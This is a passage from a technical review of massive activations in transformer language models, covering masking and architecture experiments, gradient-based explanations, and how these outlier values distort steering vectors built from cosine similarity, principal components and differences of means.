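In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on instruction data. They call the method "training-free" when they applied the mask only after this fine-tuning. In the other version, they also applied it during fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracy on five tests of knowledge and reasoning, with the mask in every layer from the one where massive activations emerge onwards.

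| Mask rate | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask active during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 64.43 | 64.43 |
| 0.1 | 64.91 | 64.92 |
| 0.3 | 64.88 | 64.73 |
| 0.5 | 64.74 | 64.76 |
| 0.7 | 64.63 | 64.88 |
| 1.0 | 37.89 | 62.24 |

The gains are at most half a percentage point on every test except XSTest. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five scores, while training with it raised three and lowered two. The unmasked accuracy on StrategyQA is 64.15 in one table and 65.15 in another, a difference larger than the improvement on that test. On XSTest, which measures whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests, the score rose from 66.2 to between 67.2 and 79.8 when the mask acted on a single layer.

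WeMask probably works because it spares the massive activations. Shi and colleagues also tried masking the spike token's largest values, which include the massive activations by definition. Accuracy fell from 80.3% to 49.2% on PIQA and from 86.7% to 29.1% on ARC-Challenge, both close to guessing. Removing the 70% of channels with the largest gains did no harm, so at least some of the values that the model needed and the magnitude mask removed must be in the other 30%. Masking random channels lowered PIQA accuracy to 56.0%, as one would expect if a random choice sometimes includes a spike channel. These results support reducing the secondary content of the spike token's vector more than reducing its massive activations.

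### Dependence and necessity

Zeroing massive activations can show that a trained model depends on them, but not that language models need them in general. Training adjusted the later weights to a constant that was always present, and a model that had learned to work without it might perform equally well. If zeroing does no harm, the model may still normally use the activations, because later blocks may have rebuilt the value or the model may have another way of doing the same job.

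In the last row of the WeMask table, the mask rate is 1.0, so the attention blocks receive nothing from the spike token. Applying this mask to the finished model reduced average accuracy to 37.9%, near the 34% expected from guessing. When the mask was active during fine-tuning, the model reached 62.2%, about two points below the unmasked version. Most of the accuracy loss on these tests therefore occurred because the weights had not been adapted to the mask. This suggests that the finished model depends on the spike token, but that a model trained without access to it can largely do without it.

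The fine-tuned model may have learned to use a token whose input is all zeros as its attention sink, so this result does not show that attention can work without one. Unless a head adds bias terms, an input of zeros produces a key and a value of zeros, and a token with a zero value can absorb attention without adding anything to the output. Massive activations also remained in the model's residual stream, where the feed-forward blocks could still use them.

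## Training models that do not have them

Language models can learn to predict text just as well without massive activations if their design puts something else in their place. In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested this with a change to attention. If spike tokens serve to give each head a constant key and a constant value, a head with such a pair of its own should have no use for them. They therefore added two learned vectors to every head, a key $k'$ and a value $v'$, which enter the softmax like those of an extra token:

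$$o_t = \frac{e^{q_t\cdot k'/\sqrt{m}}\,v' + \sum_{j\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}\,v_j}{e^{q_t\cdot k'/\sqrt{m}} + \sum_{j\le t} e^{q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}}$$

Each head in GPT-2 has 64 coordinates, so these explicit attention biases add 128 numbers per head. A head with no useful output can put most of its attention weight on $k'$.

Sun and colleagues trained three versions of a small GPT-2: a standard one, one with a dedicated sink token before every text, and one with explicit attention biases. All three performed equally well at the end of training. The first two had massive activations, while in the third the largest values grew only gradually with depth. The sink token probably couldn't replace massive activations because it passes through the same layers as any other token and gets its keys and values from its hidden state, which the network still has to make distinctive. The explicit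 biases $k'$ and $v'$ are instead separate parameters in every head. The experiment shows that a small model can do without massive activations, but not that they are useless, since the biases do the job that Sun and colleagues attribute to massive activations.

### Changing one part of a 7B model at a time

Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the question at a larger scale by training 7B models, each with one change to the design or the training recipe. In the table, the sink ratio is the share of heads with an attention sink, and the spike is the largest activation.

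| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization with QKNorm | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Conditional gate per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Conditional gate per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One conditional gate per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |

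Sandwich normalization adds a second RMSNorm at the output of each block:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big)$$

With a learned gain of 1, a block of this model can then add at most 64 to any channel, so no single step-up block can write a value in the thousands. Reaching 520 would take at least nine blocks, or gains well above 1.

The QKNorm variant still normalizes the output, but on the input side it normalizes only the queries and keys. Its largest activation is 92, below the threshold of 100. The researchers conclude that the baseline model produces massive activations mainly to influence queries and keys. Another possible reason for the variant's smaller activations is that its values and feed-forward blocks read the residual stream at its raw size, so a number in the thousands would disrupt them. RMSNorm normally prevents this disruption.

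DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with $\tanh(\alpha x)$, applied to each channel separately, where $\alpha$ is learned. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an activation of 2,600 becomes 1.0 and one of 0.2 becomes 0.1, which reduces the ratio between them from 13,000 to 10. A large value in one channel no longer shrinks the others, so it cannot produce the sparse, nearly constant vector that RMSNorm produces. The model still has the highest sink ratio in the table and uses the first token as its sink, through a mechanism the paper does not identify.

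These results show that attention sinks and massive activations can change independently. Three of the designs had about as many sinks as the baseline or more, but much smaller spikes. Training only on later positions produced fewer sinks and a much larger spike.

Conditional gates, which let a head reduce its output without a sink, lower the spikes as well as the sink ratio. The model computes their factors, which lie between 0 and 1, from the token's normalized hidden state $x_t$:

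$$\tilde o_t = \sigma(W_g\,x_t) \odot o_t$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. Gates whose factors were fixed, or depended only on a token's position or embedding, left spikes of 1,755 to 1,966, so about half of the reduction does not require the gate to respond to context. A single conditional gate shared by all heads of a token lowered the spike by 92%, but almost a third of the heads kept a sink.

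Changing the feed-forward block, which writes the massive activations in the baseline, was less effective. An older two-layer design with the GELU function still produced a spike of 3,369. Using a single linear layer reduced the spike to 688, and using only attention blocks reduced it to 637, but both models predicted text worse (perplexities of 12.5 and 10.8). In these two models, the values build up over many layers. The quadratic amplifier therefore explains why the rise is abrupt in ordinary models, but training produces large values even without it.

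The table supports, within limits, the claim that designs without large spikes can perform equally well. It gives one result per design, so differences of 0.1 in perplexity mean little. It also gives no medians, so it is unclear whether the values between 153 and 520 meet the full definition of a massive activation. The paper's text gives the amount of training as 100 billion tokens, but the listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, amount to 10 billion. Either figure is small by current standards, so a benefit that appears only late in training would not show.

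### Gated attention in longer training runs

The best evidence from longer training comes from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team. It compares more than 30 variants of two models, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. One is a dense model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the other is a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters that uses about 2.5 billion of them for each token.

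In the larger model, a gate on every coordinate of the attention output lowered average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. The 201 million parameters these gates add do not explain the gain, since adding four more experts, with 400 million parameters in total, lowered perplexity only to 5.964. A gate with one factor per head adds only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.792.

The gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites activation sizes from the same study, in which the mean largest activation fell from about 1,053 to about 94. The paper also cites a variant in which all heads share one gate. This variant reduced the activations but left 30.1% of attention on the first token, much like the single gate in the 7B experiment.

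Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer version of the dense model failed to train without gates, while the gated version reached a perplexity of 7.078, slightly better than at a lower rate. This suggests that training can remain stable without massive activations, at least when gates are available, but it doesn't show that a model is better without them. Qiu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to the nonlinear step that the gate adds between two linear maps and to the sparsity it creates in the output of attention.

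### Why training favours large values

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) sets out the theory mentioned earlier, that a very large vector protects a sink token from excessive updates. This would explain why training keeps enlarging massive activations even though normalization cancels most of the effect on later blocks. The theory concerns the backward pass, the part of training that computes how each number in the network should change.

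Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to a head's output at token $t$. The gradient that reaches the value vector of an earlier token $s$ is

$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

The attention weights that multiply a token's value in the forward pass also multiply the gradients passed back to it. If 2,000 tokens each give half their attention to the first token, the weights on the gradients it receives add up to 1,000, while those for each other token add up to about 0.5 on average. The size of the total gradient depends on how much the individual gradients cancel. In the models that Chen and colleagues measured, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 positions. They call this a gradient sink. Most of the excess came through the values, and some through the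 keys.

RMSNorm can weaken this gradient before it reaches earlier layers. On the way back, it multiplies the length of a gradient by at most

$$\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where the $\gamma_i$ are the learned gains. A longer vector therefore lets less gradient through. In the LLaMA2-7B example used earlier, the limit is about 95 times lower for the first token than for an ordinary one. The protection keeps increasing with the activation's size, long after the effect on the forward pass has levelled off.

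To test the idea, Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients in another way. Their modification, V-scale, shortens each value vector by a factor that depends on its length:

$$\hat v = \frac{r}{r + C}\,v, \qquad r = \lVert v\rVert^2$$

Each head learns its own constant $C$. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. For $r = C/10$, gradients perpendicular to $v$ shrink to 9% of their size and gradients along $v$ to 26%. For $r = 10C$, the figures are 91% and 107%, so V-scale barely affects long value vectors.

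In a 0.3B-parameter model, V-scale reduced the median strength of the gradient sink from 40.3 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained, but the first token's vector became much shorter. A 1B-parameter model showed the same pattern. V-scale also shortens the values, so a 0.3B control model used ordinary values in the forward pass and applied the V-scale rule only to gradients. The first token's vector again became much shorter, and most sinks remained.

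The control is the clearest evidence that gradients help cause massive activations, because each forward step uses the same formulas as in the baseline. Chen and colleagues do not rule out that the optimizer, the data or numerical precision also contribute, and the experiments covered only dense Llama-like models of up to 1 billion parameters.

The larger V-scale model performed about as well as its baseline on standard tests. It was better at finding one of several facts in a long text (62.0% against 48.3% at 8,192 tokens), but results on harder searches for a single fact were mixed. Under 8-bit quantization with a fixed range for activations, the baseline's retrieval accuracy fell almost to zero at 2,048 tokens, while the V-scale model kept much of its retrieval ability.

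Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, apply the gradient account to gated attention. A gate multiplies each term of the gradient sum by a factor of at most 1, so it weakens the gradient at the sink token even when attention stays the same. They trained two models with the Pythia-410M architecture, one with gates and one without. Gating lowered the relative gradient at the first token from 25.4 to 5.7 and their measure of massive activations from 320 to 67.4. Average attention to the first token also fell, from 8.4% to 1.3%. Because attention and gradients fell together, we cannot tell from this comparison alone which decline shrank the activations.

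The DynamicTanh result is equally ambiguous. DynamicTanh acts on each channel separately, so a massive activation could neither produce a constant key nor shield the token's other channels from gradients. The forward-pass and gradient explanations therefore both predict small spikes. Both could be true, since a vector that gives attention a stable key can also shield its token from gradients during training.

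### The role of the optimizer

In 2024, Prannay Kaul and colleagues attributed large activations to Adam, the usual optimizer. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, which gives individual channels a special status that the network's linear maps do not give them. Their alternative, OrthoAdam, rotates the gradients before computing the steps, then rotates the steps back. Sun and colleagues (2026) mention it among attempts to remove both attention sinks and massive activations.

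Someone who edits hidden states would need to know whether any vectors are still unusually long, as well as whether the large single values are gone. A rotation can spread a vector over thousands of channels without shortening it. For example, a vector with one channel at 3,000 and the rest at zero has the same length as one with 4,096 channels at about 47. The second has no massive activation by the usual definition, but its token would still dominate an average or a principal component.

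Changing the learning rate or AdamW's $\beta_2$ did not remove the spikes in the 7B model. Across five learning rates, the spike size ranged from 1,447 to 3,818. Changing $\beta_2$, the decay rate for the optimizer's running average of squared gradients, from 0.95 to 0.9 gave a spike of 2,832, and changing it to 0.999 gave 1,855. Smaller spikes did not always come with better predictions. The learning rate that gave the best perplexity (10.0) produced a spike of 3,773, while the run with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ had a smaller spike but a worse perplexity (10.7).

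### A test that favours function

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from a different change. The residual stream normally holds both the blocks' intermediate results and the prediction that the output layer reads. Massive activations might be a makeshift solution to the conflict between these two roles, providing a stable signal that survives everything later blocks write. If so, a model that stores its prediction separately should not need them.

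Vemula's design, called Ledger Residuals, therefore has two streams. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$. The commitment stream $C$ only accumulates:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell)$$

The gate $c_\ell$, between 0 and 1, controls how much each block commits, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the output layer reads only $C$. The table shows results for models with 290 million parameters. The ratio is the largest average magnitude of any channel over all tokens, divided by that of the median channel. Concentration is the magnitude of the leading channel at the first token divided by its average over all tokens. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same channel leads.

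| Stream | Ratio | Concentration | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Standard model with QKNorm | 6.8 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Ledger, commitment stream | 7.0 | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| Ledger with a stronger penalty on commitments | 6.3 | 4.69 | 0.96 |
| Ledger, scratch stream | 17.8 | 2.63 | 0.50 |

All four models predicted text about equally well. The commitment stream's outlier was smaller than the standard model's but more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on commitments made it even more concentrated. The models with 160 million parameters gave similar results, with a ratio of 13 and a concentration of 3.04 in the commitment stream. Vemula infers that the model relies on this feature and rebuilds it in whatever stream it uses for its output.

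The measurements do not establish that the rebuilt feature is a massive activation. In the standard model, the leading channel is no larger at the first token than elsewhere, which makes it an outlier feature. In a 4,096-token text in LLaMA2-13B, a massive activation of 1,264 at the first token, with values of about 0.4 everywhere else in that channel, would give the channel a ratio of only 1.8 but a concentration of almost 1,800. Multiplying the ratio by the concentration in the table gives a rough size for the leading channel at the first token. In the commitment stream, this is 24 to 30 times a typical channel, whereas the usual definition requires about 1,000 times.

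The commitment stream may also have copied the outlier instead of rebuilding it. It receives its content from the scratch stream through a map that starts training as the identity, and channel 22 leads in both streams. The higher persistence under the stronger penalty could be a side effect, because a stream that changes less from layer to layer tends to keep the same leading channel.

### Whether the two readings conflict

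The results of Vemula and of Sun and colleagues (2026) are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Ledger Residuals give the output layer its own stream, but they keep softmax attention and the normalization of each block's input, and they add no conditional attention gate. Heads must still assign all their attention to some tokens, and gradients still collect at the tokens that receive it. If these features cause massive activations, the activations should survive the change. The Ledger Residuals experiment is therefore evidence against the explanation that the residual stream's double role causes massive activations, but it provides little evidence about the other explanations.

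Calling massive activations an "artefact" also blurs the difference between a trained model depending on them and language models needing them in general. The gated and renormalized models suggest there is no general need. Vemula's own comparison fits this, because adding QKNorm to the standard model reduced its outlier to a quarter of its size with no clear loss in prediction. Sun and colleagues can therefore describe massive activations both as implicit parameters and as a by-product of pre-norm design.

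The small scale of some experiments is another reason for caution. Vemula's 290M models reached a perplexity of about 56, higher than the 160M models' 41, which suggests that the larger models had relatively little training. The 7B experiments used models closer in size to those people edit, and the Qwen experiments used far more data. The evidence so far suggests that massive activations serve a function in standard transformers that other components can take over.

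### What to expect in released models

Developers have adopted several of these changes, but one cannot reliably tell from a technique's name whether a model that uses it has massive activations. The table combines published descriptions of the models with measurements from this and earlier sections.

| Model | Relevant design | Evidence on massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B and 14B | pre-norm with QKNorm | present |
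| Gemma-3 | normalization before and after each block | present and very large |
| OLMo-2-7B | normalization after each block, with QKNorm | absent |
| Qwen3-Next | conditional gates | much smaller in test models with such gates |
| gpt-oss | learned sink term in each head | mixed results for similar designs |
| Kimi K3 | gates, linear attention, attention residuals | a pilot with very small models |

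OLMo-2-7B closely resembles the QKNorm variant in the 7B experiment, and neither model has massive activations. Normalizing queries and keys is not enough to remove them when the blocks keep their ordinary input normalization and can produce outputs of any size. Qwen3 is built this way, and nearly every first token in it spikes.

Gemma-3 seems to contradict the result for sandwich normalization, since it uses the same arrangement but has some of the largest activations on record. The learned gains of the output normalization probably explain this. With gains of 1, a hundred blocks of width 4,096 could add up to at most 6,400 in one channel, far below the values above 65,500 that Owen and colleagues found. Larger gains would raise this limit. Owen and colleagues also found that the magnitudes in Gemma-3 keep growing from layer to layer, which fits a design in which each block can add only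 a limited amount.

Kim and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next uses the gate that Qiu and colleagues tested. Its largest activations are therefore probably much smaller than Qwen3's, although the measurements come from the test models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, give each attention head a learned number that enters the softmax denominator. This resembles the explicit attention biases that removed massive activations from GPT-2, but without a value vector. However, Vemula points to earlier work in which a similar change, adding 1 to the denominator, removed the attention sinks but not the massive activations, so a learned term may not remove them either.

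Kimi K3, a 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters, departs further from the standard design. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention, which keeps a running memory of fixed size and has no softmax, and the other 24 use gated attention. Attention residuals replace the usual running sum, so each layer's input is a weighted average of the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. A large value from an early block would then carry through to a later layer only to the extent that the layer gives that block weight. According to Rizwan and colleagues, the model's technical report gives benchmark scores but no measurements of sinks.

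Their own pilot compared four models with about 1 million parameters each, trained on sequences of 96 tokens. They recorded the largest activation in each layer and averaged it over the layers. Adding gates to a softmax model lowered this average from 74.9 to 36.2. A model with a mixture of linear and gated layers averaged 97.9, and adding attention residuals lowered that to 38.9. These results are weak evidence about Kimi K3, because both models with linear layers failed to learn the retrieval task, scoring below chance, and their linear layers lacked a correction step that Kimi K3 uses.

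The pilot's gates stayed mostly open after training, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the models of Qiu and colleagues. Attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1% with gating, while it ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the same ungated model. Rizwan and colleagues therefore call the effect of gating on attention sinks inconclusive at this scale.

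Changing the training task had a clearer effect. When the loss covered only the final answer instead of every position, the ungated model's attention to the first token fell to 4.9% and its average largest activation fell to 26.2, while its retrieval accuracy stayed about the same. Both main explanations predict this, because fewer positions need a way to ignore the context and fewer gradients flow back to the first token.

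If a model's design doesn't settle whether it has massive activations, an editor can check by running a short text through it, once with the BOS token and once without, and recording the largest and median magnitudes at every layer. The length of each token's vector is also worth recording, because a design that removes large single values can still leave one token with a vector far longer than the rest.

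## How they distort the directions that editing methods extract

Editing methods usually find the direction to add to a hidden state, or project out of it, by comparing angles, computing principal components or subtracting one average from another. Massive activations can dominate all three calculations. The distortion is severe in some methods and absent in others, depending mostly on which tokens are included. Many steering methods read only the last token of a prompt, which rarely has massive activations.

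### Cosine similarity depends on a few channels

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is a sum with one term per channel:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, used this sum to measure what each channel contributes. They ran Wikipedia text through the 768-channel versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In the two layers of each model where random tokens were most alike, the three largest channels contributed at least 81% of the average similarity. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single channel contributed more than 99%. Timkey and van Schijndel call such channels rogue dimensions.

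A channel with a large constant value would raise every similarity without changing which pairs look most alike. To rule this out, they deleted the largest channels and calculated how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining channels could explain. These are the results for the final layer:

| Model | Largest channel deleted | Three largest deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
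| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |

The dominant channel in XLNet is an outlier feature, averaging 180 in the final layer while the other channels average about −0.08. In GPT-2 and RoBERTa, part of the effect comes from the first token. In layers 2 to 11, pairs of tokens at position 0 had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens at other positions.

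Spike tokens in LLaMA2-7B have cosine similarities close to 1 with one another. The two spike channels would contribute only roughly 0.02 to the similarity between the first token and an ordinary token whose channel values are about 0.5. Cosine similarity then shows whether a token is a spike token and almost nothing else.

Timkey and van Schijndel also zeroed single channels in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the channels that dominated similarity barely affected the predictions. This is consistent with the collapse caused by zeroing massive activations in an early layer, because few blocks remain to process the value so late in the network.

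Of four corrections tested against human ratings of word similarity, standardization worked best. It subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and it improved agreement with the ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting only the mean failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary too much from token to token. Subtracting the mean and removing the top seven principal components failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Comparing the ranks of the channels instead of their values helped in every layer, though often less than standardization did.

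If the sample includes first tokens, standardization can almost eliminate from the comparison what a channel encodes at ordinary tokens. Suppose a channel is 2,557 at the first token of every 128-token text and between −0.5 and 0.5 elsewhere. Its standard deviation is then about 225, so after standardization the ordinary tokens differ by less than 0.005 in that channel.

### Principal components find the first token

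A small group of extremely long vectors can determine PC1. If one token in $T$ is a first token, and its vector differs from the average ordinary vector by $s$, the variance along $s$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big(1-\frac{1}{T}\Big)\lVert s\rVert^2$$

For LLaMA2-7B, $\lVert s \rVert$ is about 3,044. In texts of 50 tokens, the first tokens therefore contribute a variance of about 182,000. If ordinary vectors have a length of 32, as assumed earlier, their total variance over all directions is at most about 1,000. PC1 would then account for more than 99% of the total variance and separate first tokens from all others. Texts would need to be about 9,000 tokens long for ordinary tokens to contribute as much variance as first tokens. The same problem affects the training of sparse autoencoders.

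Representation engineering, a family of steering methods from 2023, also uses principal components but largely avoids this problem. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a procedure that runs pairs of contrasting prompts, subtracts one prompt's last-token vector from the other's, and takes the first principal component of the differences. Because the procedure reads the last token by default, the first token's vector is not part of the calculation.

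If each prompt's hidden states are averaged before computing principal components, the first token contributes its vector divided by the number of tokens. The averages of short and long prompts therefore differ along the spike direction, and PC1 could mostly reflect prompt length.

### How prompt length gets into a difference of means

The most common steering vector is a difference of means. An editor runs one set of prompts that express a concept and another that don't, averages the hidden states of each set, and subtracts. If each prompt's vector is the average over all its tokens, a first-token value of $m$ adds $m/T$ to the spike channel. The difference between the sets therefore contains an error of

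$$e = m\left(\overline{1/T_{+}} - \overline{1/T_{-}}\right)$$

where the bars denote averages over the prompts with the concept ($+$) and without it ($-$).

In LLaMA2-7B, a first-token value of 2,622 adds 52.4 to the channel's mean over a 50-token prompt and 43.7 over a 60-token prompt. If the prompts in the two sets have these lengths, the difference in length alone adds 8.7 to one channel of the steering vector, regardless of the concept. The table repeats the calculation for other models, using the largest magnitudes given earlier.

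| Model | Largest magnitude | Added at 50 tokens | Added at 60 tokens | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 301 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 25.3 | 21.1 | 4.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 8.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 142.0 | 118.3 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,057 | 181.1 | 151.0 | 30.2 |

The second spike channel of LLaMA2-7B adds an error of about 5.2, which brings the length of the error vector to about 10. If the concept shifted the average by a vector of length 5 (an invented figure) perpendicular to this error, the extracted direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the true one.

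The error can remain even when both sets have the same average prompt length, because the formula averages $1/T$, not $T$. Suppose every prompt in one set has 50 tokens, while half the prompts in the other have 25 and half have 75. Both sets average 50 tokens, but the error in LLaMA2-7B is 17.5. Pooling all the tokens of a set into one average, instead of averaging each prompt first, would remove this particular error.

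Delimiters can cause an error even when all the prompts have the same length. If the prompts in only one set contain a full stop, and the activation there is 802, as it probably is in LLaMA2-7B, that activation adds 16.0 to a 50-token average. Sets that contrast full sentences with fragments, or formal with casual writing, could easily differ in this way.

The first-token error cancels exactly if all prompts have the same length and start with the same token, such as BOS, with the first token's hidden state then identical in every prompt. If the prompts start with different words, the error cancels only approximately. Sun and colleagues report a standard deviation of 141 for the largest value in LLaMA2-7B, which implies a leftover error of about 0.4 with 100 prompts of 50 tokens in each set. Subtracting the first-token vectors of two single prompts would typically leave an error of about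 200.

The error does not arise if the editor reads hidden states only at tokens without massive activations. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), a widely used difference-of-means method, uses the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. In LLaMA2-7B, this is safe as long as that token is not the first full stop or line break. In models such as Mistral-7B, commas and some function words can also have massive activations, so the choice of token needs checking.

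### Choosing which tokens to read

The simplest way to fix an average distorted by massive activations is to leave out the first token. When every prompt starts with BOS, this loses no information about the concept, because the hidden state at BOS is the same in every prompt. But it is not always enough, because some models, probably including Qwen2.5-7B, also have massive activations at later positions. A safer rule is to leave out every token whose vector is many times longer than the median. This would also discard some delimiters, which might carry a little information about the text.

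Another option is to average only over the tokens in the model's response, which excludes the prompt's first token but keeps any spike tokens there. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) builds its vectors from differences averaged this way because they steered better than the alternative.

Reading one chosen position avoids averaging but depends on finding the right token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that a fixed position often held padding or an end-of-sequence token, so it switched to the closing parenthesis of the multiple-choice answer and adjusted the position for each model.

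*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses many tokens but subtracts them in pairs. It matches each token from the positive texts with the token from the negative texts that is nearest by cosine distance. Spike tokens should therefore pair with other spike tokens, so that subtraction removes most of their shared direction. But cosine distance ignores length, so if a first token in LLaMA2-7B paired with a delimiter, the subtraction would leave 1,820 in the largest channel.

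### Mean-centring and counterbalanced subtraction

Mean-centring subtracts the average hidden state of general text from the average of the texts that show the desired behaviour. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, start from the assumption that a hidden state is the sum of a behaviour vector $f$, an offset $b$ common to all tokens, and noise:

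$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

Averaging activations over many tokens removes most of the noise. Centring, which subtracts the average activation over general text, removes the shared offset $b$. Without centring, GPT-2 XL vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all favoured the same top five tokens, starting with "unthinkable" and "enormous". With centring, the top tokens included "enchanted" for fantasy and "interstellar" for science fiction.

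Centring also improved steering. At layer 15 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, from 29.2% to 45.7%. It brought no gain at some other layers. Jorgensen and colleagues expected the largest gains where hidden states lie furthest to one side of the origin, but the gains did not follow this pattern across layers.

Earlier methods that subtract an opposite, such as "Hate" from "Love", may work partly because they implicitly perform mean-centring. Suppose the average activation for sports stories is *sports + story + offset*. Subtracting the average for general text leaves *sports + story*, and subtracting the average for stories of many genres leaves only *sports*. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" also removes the offset, but the resulting direction pushes away from hate as well as towards love.

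The offset includes much more than massive activations. Timkey and van Schijndel found a similarity of 0.62 between GPT-2 tokens at later positions, which shows that ordinary tokens also share a large component. The benefit of centring therefore does not measure how much harm massive activations do.

Mean-centring can leave a larger first-token error than an ordinary contrast. If the stories have 60 tokens each and the general texts have 1,000, the first token in LLaMA2-7B adds 43.7 to the story average but only 2.6 to the general one, so subtraction leaves an error of 41.1. To avoid this, the two sets need the same share of first tokens, or both averages should exclude them. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) still describes subtracting the mean of the full dataset as a common solution when no matched opposites exist.

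### Whitening, projection and limits on channels

Whitening rescales the directions of a dataset so that all have equal variance. Applied to the variation within each set, it turns the difference of means $v$ into the Fisher direction, the linear direction that best separates the two sets relative to their internal spread:

$$w \propto S_W^{-1} v$$

Here $S_W$ is the within-class scatter matrix, which measures how much examples in the same set vary along each direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) shows that $w$ and $v$ point the same way when this scatter is equal in all directions. The scatter is far from equal for prompt averages that include massive activations if the prompts vary in length.

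Whitening helps if prompt lengths vary widely within each set, because the spike direction then has a large variance and whitening shrinks its contribution. But if all positive prompts have 50 tokens and all negative ones have 60, the variance within each set is close to zero. Length then separates the sets perfectly, and whitening amplifies the spike direction's contribution. Whitening also needs many examples, because a few hundred prompts are too few to estimate the covariance across 4,096 dimensions without regularization.

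Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, use a related method. They average over all prompt tokens, subtract the mean of many classes, and keep only the part of the vector in directions along which the target class varies more than the others. They name prompt length as a possible contaminant but tested topic instead. Using ten concepts, they drew about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. This lowered the steering score of the mean-centred vector from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale of 0 to 2. The vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Their projection reduced the similarity to 0.071 and raised the score to 0.543.

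This is the closest available test of a contaminated mean, and it shows that one unwanted direction can halve the effect of steering. A spike direction might not have the same effect, since a topic direction pushes the model towards particular content. The projection might also fail to remove an error caused by differences in prompt length. If the target prompts vary more in length than those of the other classes, the method would keep the spike direction because it looks like variation specific to the target.

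A simpler remedy is to mask the spike channels by setting them to zero in the finished steering vector. This handles spikes at both first tokens and delimiters, and it removes two of the 4,096 channels in LLaMA2-7B. Masking loses more if those channels also carry information at ordinary tokens. It also leaves smaller errors in other channels. The fifth-largest value in LLaMA2-7B, 157, would still cause an error of 0.5 in the example with 50 and 60 tokens if it belonged to the first token.

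Clipping limits every value before averaging. With a limit of 10, the error from the first token would be at most 0.03 in any channel in the same example. But clipping would also distort outlier features, which can exceed 10 at many ordinary tokens. There appears to be no published test of whether masking or clipping yields better steering vectors.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) lists another option, the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. In LLaMA2-7B, a single first token among 50 tokens would shift the mean by about 61. It would shift the geometric median by only about 0.7 if the ordinary vectors lie about 32 from their centre in all directions. The median must be taken over individual tokens to give this protection, because if each prompt's tokens are averaged first, every resulting vector contains the error and the median cannot remove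 it.

### Direct comparisons of last-token and average readings

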